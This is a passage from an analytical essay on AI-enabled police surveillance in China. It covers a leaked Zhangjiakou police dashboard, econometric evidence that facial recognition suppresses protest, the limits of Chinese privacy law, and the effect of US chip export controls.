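One police system is harder to classify. In 2026, the pseudonymous researcher NetAskari found an unsecured online dashboard for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city in Hebei that hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics. He described it to the German broadcaster DW in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026).

The dashboard had a tab for journalists' files, which listed almost every foreign correspondent based in Beijing around 2021, with passport photographs, mobile numbers and visa details. NetAskari found his own record there. The system also held the carriage and seat details of people arriving in the city by train, and photographs from the ticket gates at ski resorts. It could record where someone bought petrol or shopped, and whether they often visited "petition areas".

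Some foreigners had the label "trackable", which could alert police as soon as the person entered an area. Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for The Telegraph, was one of them. According to Human Rights in China, the system had recorded her 78 times at one intersection. It also had a graph of her associates. It drew such graphs partly by counting how often cameras had photographed people together.

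The dashboard was a demonstration version. Chinascope's *China’s Shadow Net* adds that it was not yet fully connected to live data, though it contained real records. In them, NetAskari found the movements of acquaintances who had recently been skiing in Zhangjiakou. Someone had clearly collected and combined the information, but the dashboard doesn't show that officers in Zhangjiakou ever received an alert about a journalist or acted on one.

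The likeliest use of a separate list of journalists is to watch reporters and the people they meet. An Olympic host has ordinary reasons to know which foreigners are in town, such as finding a tourist who goes missing on a mountain, but a list of journalists is harder to justify that way. NetAskari told Zheng that police no longer need to send two or three cars to follow a reporter. Zheng explains that the system has access to mobile payments, ticket purchases and social networks, and adds that if it detects a reporter meeting certain people, police can phone and intimidate them.

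That is plausible, but Zheng goes too far in writing that the authorities can "perfectly anticipate" a journalist's itinerary. A train ticket shows police where a reporter will arrive, but it doesn't show whom she will meet after leaving her phone in a hotel. The system's alerts are faster than having officers follow someone, but like the old blacklists, they only cover people police have already labelled.

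Similar systems are on sale for use on residents. In 2025, police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System", Zheng reports. The name suggests the same kind of combined file, but it doesn't show whose files the police wanted to combine.

### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

The cases above show what police have done to individuals, but finding out whether the technology affects the amount of protest requires data from many places. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, and whether the technology then reduced unrest.

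The four economists measured unrest using a database that software compiles from news reports. It contained 9,267 relevant events in China from 2014 to 2020, divided into protests, public demands and threats, such as boycott threats. To track purchases, they matched the sellers in nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 facial recognition companies, which gave them 28,023 public security contracts. In one from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

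Their first test compares each prefecture, the level of government between province and county, with itself over time. In simplified form, the equation is:

police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between prefectures, such as one always having more people or more unrest than another. The quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country at once, such as a new national programme. The controls account for differences in income, population and government revenue. β measures the remaining link between a change in local unrest and the purchases that follow.

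Beraja and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in unrest events was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in police contracts the following quarter. On their summary figures, 18 more events than usual in one quarter would mean about 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, rose sharply in the following quarter and then faded. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

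The timing suggests that officials were reacting to unrest, but something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A factory closure, for example, might lead to protests and also to a new police budget. The economists therefore looked for unrest that arose partly because of the weather. They used a statistical procedure to select from 18 weather measures, including thunder and visibility, combined with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

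The second test asks whether the equipment worked. Comparing protest in places with and without it would be misleading, because restless places buy more. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the weather that usually goes with unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI:

unrest = a × AI stock + b × favourable weather + c × (AI stock × favourable weather) + other effects

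"Favourable" weather here means weather that favours unrest. In the basic version, a one-unit rise in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 units (b) in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the rise was 0.69 units, about a quarter less (c = −0.23).

Cameras alone had no such effect. In prefectures that had accumulated both cameras and facial recognition, the combination weakened the effect of the weather by more than half. In the crime studies, ordinary cameras could deter thieves without anyone watching, but Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that cameras deter protesters only when software can identify people. A protester in a large crowd may not mind being filmed if nobody can identify them. The 2026 upgrade, which adds AI to existing cameras, might therefore do more against protest than against theft.

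This result held when the economists accounted for past unrest, local leaders' chances of promotion and police hiring. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies had no clear effect on unrest, so the finding probably isn't just a sign of modern, well-run local government.

### How far to trust the result

The study is the best available evidence that police AI suppresses protest, but nearly all of the reduction came when conditions favoured protest. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with only about 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or roughly 0.15 fewer events per quarter. Where police had bought both cameras and AI, unrest in average weather was higher, perhaps because they had equipped the places where they expected trouble.

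The first result also implies a small effect in a typical prefecture. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, but the standard deviation was about 18, so a few must have had far more. If the relationship is linear, it takes about 27 extra events to produce one extra contract, so a single protest would hardly change local purchases.

I would expect critics to concentrate on the measurements.

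The unrest figures come from news reports, and protests made up only about a quarter of the events in an average prefecture. If well-equipped police also became better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall even if it didn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which should be censored to different degrees.

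The purchase figures are also approximate. The economists identified facial recognition purchases mainly by the seller, and their list of companies includes Hikvision, which also sells ordinary cameras. They counted "smart city" and urban management offices as public security buyers, along with the police.

The weather method's estimates depend partly on how a computer randomly divides the data. The main estimate of how unrest affects purchases was about 0.38, but when the economists repeated the procedure with 100 different random starting points, the median was 0.24. That is still positive and close to the simpler estimate of 0.2, so 0.24 is the safer figure to use. In the second test, officials could not control the weather, but they did choose how much AI to buy. Police who bought more of it may also have recruited more informants or put more pressure on protesters' families.

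Beraja and colleagues find that repression helped China's AI industry. Within two years of its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, including products for private customers. It was also about three times as likely to begin exporting. Police contracts in places with protests may therefore have helped fund better surveillance elsewhere. The researchers do not argue that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

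The study's purchase data end in 2019, before vision-language models and most current behaviour alerts. CSIS reports that the researchers could not retrieve complete data for 2019 or later. Repeating the test on the new upgrade would require contracts from 2024 onwards and a record of unrest that does not depend on what Chinese media choose to report.

### Why the equipment has two purposes

On New Year's Eve in 2014, a crush on Shanghai's riverfront killed 36 people. A crowd alarm might have saved some of them, so cities have good reason to install one, even though the same cameras and software can detect a protest. Whether the alarm is used to protect crowds or to suppress protests depends on how officials set it up and what they do when it goes off.

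| Choice | To prevent a crush | To stop a protest |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too many people per square metre | Even a small group in a sensitive place |
| Location | Stations, stadiums, riverfronts | Government offices, courts, public squares |
| Who gets the alert | Station staff, ambulance crews | Police, stability maintenance officials |
| Response | Open exits and hold back new arrivals | Disperse people and find the organisers |
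| Records | Head counts | Faces, names and phone numbers |

A tender for cameras may not specify any of these choices, as in Zhangjiang, and officials can change them later. For example, a town could install the alarm for a lantern festival in February, then lower the threshold outside its government office in March when unpaid workers start to gather there.

Some specifications reveal a purpose. An alarm for non-Han people has no obvious safety use, since preventing a crush doesn't require knowing anyone's ethnicity. Face recognition is more ambiguous, because police can use it to find either a pickpocket or a protest organiser in a crowd. Drones are similarly ambiguous. Human Rights in China reports that Hong Kong police use automated drone patrols to find gamblers and people who have overstayed their visas. Its *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that the group Tibet Watch used police tenders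 and other procurement records to document drone fleets in Tibet for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest.

The law can also define dissent as a crime. Turquoise Roof and Tibet Watch's *Weaponising Big Data* examines a police platform in Tibet used to carry out a policy of treating peaceful dissent, including support for the Dalai Lama's proposal for Tibetan autonomy, as "transnational organised crime". An officer there could truthfully say that he uses the platform only against crime, even when he uses it against people for their political opinions.

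Officials and the state-run Beijing Review present the technology as a public safety measure. That claim has some support, since the best study of China's older cameras found that they reduced crime. But police who use a camera to recover a shopkeeper's stolen scooter can also use it against a petitioner who walks past.

Maya Wang, a China researcher at Human Rights Watch, says the surveillance system's purpose is becoming more comprehensive. In her view, the authorities want to know about everyone, not only thieves or dissidents. Human Rights Watch found that Xinjiang's systems were unusually intrusive but similar in basic design to those police were planning and introducing across China.

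The purchases support her view on data collection. Police want to combine data from cameras, phones, train tickets and hotel records, and most of the people in that data have done nothing to interest them. But police attention is still selective. If a tourist and a foreign correspondent passed through the same ski-resort gate in Zhangjiakou, the system would alert police only to someone they had marked as "trackable", such as the correspondent.

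## What the upgrade changes in state control, and what limits it

Police already followed correspondents they had marked, and the upgrade lets them do it faster. It could increase control further by cutting the police labour needed for each hour of footage, drawing attention to people who are not on any list, and making more people restrain themselves because they believe someone is watching.

### Police labour

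Yaodu's 175 cameras would record 4,200 hours of video a day. If an officer could watch four screens at once for an eight-hour shift, the town would need about 131 officers a day to watch everything. With the medium alert threshold in the earlier example, one officer could check the software's alerts in about six hours.

No town employs 131 people to watch screens, so the upgrade probably replaces few jobs. It mainly makes use of video that nobody used to watch.

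Acting on the alerts still takes people. If the police sent two officers out for half an hour in response to one alert in ten, the patrols would take about 18 officer-hours a day, three times the time needed to check the alerts on a screen.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove that need. Weber argues more cautiously that AI surveillance can reduce the Party's reliance on police officers. At the Beijing conference that Vivian Wang attended, a researcher for the Ministry of Public Security suggested that robots could take over some street patrols if engineers trained them to spot things like protest banners.

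The best-documented case of software-led repression so far, in Xinjiang, needed more enforcers. The region recruited nearly 100,000 officers for the campaign in which software picked out people for detention. Anthropic may be right to cite Xinjiang as an example of repression on a scale that humans alone could not achieve, but the software also made more work for officers by giving them more people to question and detain.

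Minxin Pei, writing in China Leadership Monitor, regrets the widespread impression that the Chinese state relies mostly on advanced technology. He writes that local branches of a political police force, the Ministry of Public Security's "political security protection" bureau, do most of the domestic political spying. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also emphasises the role of people. Neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations were part of everyday life long before the new cameras.

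Anthropic's argument is about the much more capable systems it expects by 2028, so evidence from Xinjiang can't refute it. The equipment that towns are buying now saves a lot of labour in watching and searching video, but little in the work that follows.

### People on no list

The old network often missed people the police were not already watching. Behaviour alerts and text search partly fix this because neither needs a name. If a woman with no police record unrolls a banner in a square, the software can flag her before anyone knows who she is.

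But she has to unroll the banner first, and predicting that she will requires other data, such as her messages and travel. In their paper for the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, Benson and Goldstein warn that such systems treat ordinary activities, including what people read and whom they meet, as evidence of political risk. The state would then act on what it believes someone will do. That is a serious danger even if the predictions are poor, because the police can still punish people the software wrongly picks out.

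Repression also distorts some of the data that the state needs for its predictions. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that when people are afraid, AI systems are trained on evasive and censored data. Someone who expects the police to read his messages may stop writing about a protest and arrange it in person. A model trained on his messages would then learn to treat quiet accounts as low-risk, and could rate someone who complains openly as more dangerous than someone who organises carefully.

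The essay also argues that AI moves the uncertainty this creates into models, thresholds and security reviews rather than removing it. A local police chief might once have guessed how many petitioners to watch, and whoever now has to choose a number is still partly guessing.

The upgrade can therefore bring strangers to police attention for what they do on camera, but the evidence that it can reveal what they intend is much weaker.

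### Self-restraint

Alison Sile Chen-Zhao argued to Vivian Wang that people who believe they are watched restrain themselves even if the technology is inaccurate. If she is right, surveillance can restrain people without predicting what they will do.

A simple model shows when this should be true. A person will stay away from a protest if:

(p₁ − p₀) × C > B

Here p₁ is the chance of punishment he expects if he goes, and p₀ is the chance he expects if he stays home. C is how bad the punishment would be for him, and B is what he hopes to gain.

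Suppose a worker values protesting over unpaid wages at Rmb2,000 and thinks punishment would cost him Rmb10,000. He will stay at home if he thinks protesting would raise his chance of punishment by more than 20 percentage points. His decision depends only on his beliefs, so a broken camera can deter him as well as a working one if he believes it works. This supports Chen-Zhao.

The formula also suggests two limits to her argument. If the worker sees 100 colleagues protest and the police contact only three, he will probably lower his estimate of p₁. If the software is so inaccurate that police question people at random, p₀ rises too, and staying at home no longer protects him. Surveillance can be quite inaccurate and still deter people, but only if they believe that obedience makes them safer.

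Research on China gives her some support. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that pervasive monitoring makes people follow everyday rules because they regulate themselves and watch one another. But they expect the effect to weaken as people get used to surveillance and reassess the risk. In a separate article, Zhan and Chen (2025) find that overly intrusive surveillance may provoke public resistance.

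*AI-tocracy* found that ordinary cameras reduced protest only when the police also had facial recognition. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a possible explanation by separating two kinds of power that earlier studies often combined. Visible cameras lead people to restrain themselves or change where they go, while algorithms that identify people let the authorities intervene. On this account, the power to intervene matters more for reducing protest.

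PRIO notes that Chinese people still protest over land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and corruption. The anti-lockdown protests of 2022 spread despite extensive surveillance. These cases show that fear doesn't deter everyone, but they can't show how many people it kept at home. I think Chen-Zhao is right about many small acts of caution, such as deleting a post, but probably wrong if she means that accuracy hardly matters against people with a strong grievance.

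### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

In a RAND study published on 30 November 2026, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei examine "intelligentization", which means building AI into internal security work, and what Chinese security officials want it to fix. Decades of economic and social change have made the country's security problems harder to manage. Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but has not unified the fragmented bureaucracy that has to do the work.

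According to the study, AI platforms are a workaround for this problem. They are supposed to give the central authorities a better view of what is happening by collecting data from each office, without a restructuring that would merge offices or change who commands and pays them.

The divisions extend to the camera programmes. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei explains that the Ministry of Public Security runs Skynet, which only the police can access. Local political-legal committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, which the police can also use. A committee that spots someone on a Sharp Eyes camera would therefore need police help to follow him on Skynet, even if either network had better software.

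Rinaldi and Mei conclude that the AI push, which is meant to eliminate old vulnerabilities, may create new ones. For example, a shared platform can spread one county's mistake across a province, and it gives a hacker far more to steal than a county database does. It may also make leaders overconfident, since a map covered in live alerts looks reliable even if local officials entered half of the data carelessly.

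Other researchers think AI is making control more precise. Liyanage's *Tyranny of City Brain* (2024) describes a Chinese quest for "precision authoritarianism". *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a 2026 interview in Global Issues, says City Brains use AI to identify suspects, track vehicles and predict unrest.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute study is closer to this view than to RAND's. Ryan and colleagues describe an AI "justice pipeline" that runs from police surveillance through prosecutors and courts to prisons. According to a summary quoted by Schneier (2025) in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, the Party expanded its use of advanced AI fastest between 2023 and 2025 in areas including criminal justice, image censorship and control of online information.

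Both views can be right about different things. Control can be very precise when the police already know whom they want and the data is in one system. The Zhangjiakou platform had recorded one foreign correspondent 78 times at a single intersection. But when data passes through several offices, each must be able to use what the previous one sends, and Shanghai's police still lacked equipment to connect to a national system at least two years after the ministry's order. RAND's description fits the procurement evidence better for the country as a whole.

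Better AI could narrow the gap, because a language model can read two sets of records in different formats without either office having to change its database. That would be a more effective workaround, but the offices would still have to agree to share the records.

### Bad data, flattering reports and leaks

Connecting local platforms one by one quickly becomes unmanageable, since linking every pair of 30 city systems takes 435 connections (30 × 29 ÷ 2). With a common standard, each city needs only one. According to NetAskari, the provincial police bureaus are notoriously fragmented, and a major effort to consolidate their data dates to 2017. The ministry's rules for data labels, which Shanghai cited in a recent tender, suggest that this work is unfinished.

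Data in a common format can still be inaccurate. If one county lists every petitioner as a key person and its neighbour lists only those who have been to Beijing, a combined map will show far more "risk" in the first county. An analyst might then send extra officers there, who would find more petitioners because more officers were looking. The next map would then seem to confirm the first.

Few people in the system have a reason to expose such mistakes. Officials and vendors both want to look advanced, and a superior who praised a purchase doesn't want it shown to have failed. Companies at the Beijing conference had a particular motive to exaggerate because, as Vivian Wang reports, many high-ranking police officials were in the audience.

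A company may be willing to sell the police an immature system cheaply if police data helps it improve its other products. Fang Ce, who runs police business at the speech recognition company iFlytek, said police reports were especially valuable to his company because there were so many of them. He said its software could help officers analyse emergency calls and recognise when a caller was describing a crime indirectly.

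Exaggeration also weakens the central oversight that AI is supposed to improve. If a county receives 1,000 alerts, checks 200 and marks all 1,000 as resolved, the province's screen will show a perfect record. Officials in Xinjiang took similar shortcuts when the platform gave them more tasks than they could do.

Poor security is another practical limit. Benson and Goldstein describe two large leaks within about a month in 2025. The first came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that says it has worked for Chinese intelligence and military bodies. GoLaxy used social media data to profile people, then tried to manipulate them through AI personas. The second was the Geedge leak. The Zhangjiakou dashboard, which was open to anyone who found it, is a third case.

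The way the state obtains its technology makes leaks more likely. According to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security paper, leaders set broad goals, the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences develops the expertise, and companies spun off from it sell products to the authorities. Each additional company that holds a copy of the data could leak it. Leaks help researchers find out what the police are doing, but they can badly hurt the people in the files. For example, a fraudster could use someone's phone number, travel history and list of relatives to make a scam very convincing.

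### What the law requires of the police

China has three main sets of rules on police cameras and face data. None exempts the police completely, but all give them broad discretion.

The State Council presented its 2025 video regulations as a way to protect privacy better while safeguarding public security. Article 20 allows police to view or obtain footage for legal duties such as investigating cases and handling emergencies. They must follow the proper procedure, keep the footage confidential and take no more than the duty requires. Article 16 requires camera operators to record who viewed footage, what they viewed and why. If operators keep honest records, an investigator could identify an officer who used the cameras to follow his former wife.

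But the investigator would probably be another police officer. The police supervise public camera systems, including their own. Article 25 requires them to have strict internal supervision and lets anyone report abuse. Under Article 32, higher-level police or another responsible department must correct violations and discipline those involved, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. The regulations do not create an independent body to handle complaints.

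They also contain no specific rules for behaviour alerts, text search or risk ratings. They define a video system as one that collects, transmits, displays and stores images, which leaves out the analysis that local governments are now buying. Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days and then delete it if it has served its purpose, so the police could avoid deletion by finding a new purpose. It is unclear whether the rule covers the searchable records that software extracts, which Anting's supplier must keep for a year.

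The second set of rules is the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security. Wang Xiaohong signed them. Since June 2025, facial recognition equipment in public places has had to be necessary for public security and marked with clear signs. Users must assess the effect on people's rights beforehand. Anyone storing 100,000 people's faces must register with the provincial internet regulator or a higher one.

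The measures have no general exemption for the police, so on a plain reading they apply to Shanghai's watch list of about ten million faces. But they exempt research and algorithm training, and several of their protections do not apply when another law or regulation provides otherwise. One such protection normally requires face data to stay on the device and off the internet, but police could argue that their separate information network is not the internet.

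The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, ranks above both. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies, according to DigiChina's English translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Article 34 forbids them to handle personal information beyond what their legal duties require. Images from public cameras may be used only for public security unless the person shown separately consents.

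Article 13, however, allows police to handle data without consent when it is necessary for their duties, and Article 35 exempts them from notifying people if doing so would impede those duties. The law does not define "public security", so officials who regard a group of petitioners as a threat to public order can easily argue that watching them is a police duty.

### Contesting a risk label

Suppose software rates a man as high-risk because he once petitioned the provincial government, and officers keep stopping him at the railway station. The privacy law gives him several rights that might help, but each has a weakness.

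| Right | Why it may not help him |
|---|---|
| To learn that police are handling his data | Police can stay silent if telling him would impede their work |
| To see and copy his record (Article 45) | The same exception applies |
| To have errors corrected (Article 46) | He has to know about them, and police may call "high-risk" a judgement, not a fact |
| To refuse a decision made only by a machine (Article 24) | Police can say that an officer made the decision |
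| To sue if police reject his request (Article 50) | He has to bring the case in courts with little independence from the Party |

Article 24 looks like the most useful provision. It lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect their rights. But if an officer glances at the software's score before stopping someone, the police may be able to argue that no machine decided alone, even though in practice the officer may simply do what the software recommends.

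The man could also complain to a department responsible for data protection, which must tell him the result. Article 69 makes the data handler pay compensation for harm unless it can prove it was not at fault. The rule is strong as written, because he would not have to show which officer or program made the mistake. But he would still have to show that the police mishandled his data and that this harmed him, which is very difficult without seeing the record.

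People can contest a risk label in theory, but they are unlikely to succeed if the police want to keep it secret. They have a better chance of correcting a simple factual error, such as someone else's conviction on their file, if an officer tells them about it.

These laws still do some good. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* describes citizens suing over facial recognition and other surveillance before the law passed, and public objections that led some cities to ban certain uses. The Party and the State Council had named misuse of personal information as a possible threat to social stability. Jia (2024), in *Authoritarian Privacy*, finds that China also had economic, diplomatic and security reasons for passing privacy laws, but does not think they fully explain the decision. A government worried about public anger has good reason to stop a shop or a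 housing estate from abusing face data, but much less reason to let a petitioner see his police file.

### Whether chip controls slow surveillance

Because Chinese law does little to restrain the police, some American researchers and companies want to limit the technology from abroad. The United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and the US government restricted those too a year later. According to Benson and Goldstein, Chinese companies had to use their stockpiles, compete for cloud computing or accept weaker domestic chips.

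Their main evidence about surveillance is that Geedge complained of a GPU shortage and turned to simpler methods. They accept that China will find ways around the controls, and argue only that delay is valuable. A delay would give democracies time to secure their own networks and remove weaknesses in Chinese-made systems. It would also benefit the people Geedge wanted to profile.

Washington has since loosened the controls, approving sales of some more advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to vetted customers. Chinese companies quickly placed large orders, but Beijing blocked them. Benson and Goldstein attribute this partly to Beijing's wish to speed up domestic chip development. If so, Beijing was willing to accept a temporary shortage and did not put surveillance companies' need for chips first.

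Anthropic argues that computing power largely determines how good AI models are, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It says Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and training on American models' answers without permission, a form of "distillation". If Washington stopped these practices, Anthropic thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. Otherwise, it believes, the Party would have near-frontier AI for automated repression.

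Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese AI developers, and it wants Washington to punish them for distilling American models and to promote exports of American AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026) notes that Anthropic's paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence.

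A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong. A better objection is that most of the camera upgrade needs only AI PCs and cheap camera chips like Fullhan's, rather than advanced chips.

The likely effect of export controls depends on the task:

| Task | Computing needed | Likely effect of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting crowds or people crossing a line | A cheap chip in the camera | Almost none |
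| Searching a town's footage with words | A recorder or local server | Small, once a company has trained the model |
| Training a large new vision-language model | Many advanced chips | Possible delay |
| Running a large model on millions of people's messages and movements | Many advanced chips, used continuously | Probably the largest |

The first two tasks still depend partly on the third. Hikvision makes small models for its devices by distilling a much larger one, so a shortage of advanced chips could delay the next generation of cameras, but existing cameras would keep running the models they already have. Police can also do enormous harm with simple software, as they did in Xinjiang.

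At the Beijing conference, several presenters admitted that American restrictions had made their plans harder to carry out and promised to use Chinese alternatives. Chip controls therefore seem to have had some effect on the industry. They are most likely to slow companies like Geedge that want to analyse a whole population's data with large models. For a town like Yaodu, the local budget is probably a much bigger constraint.
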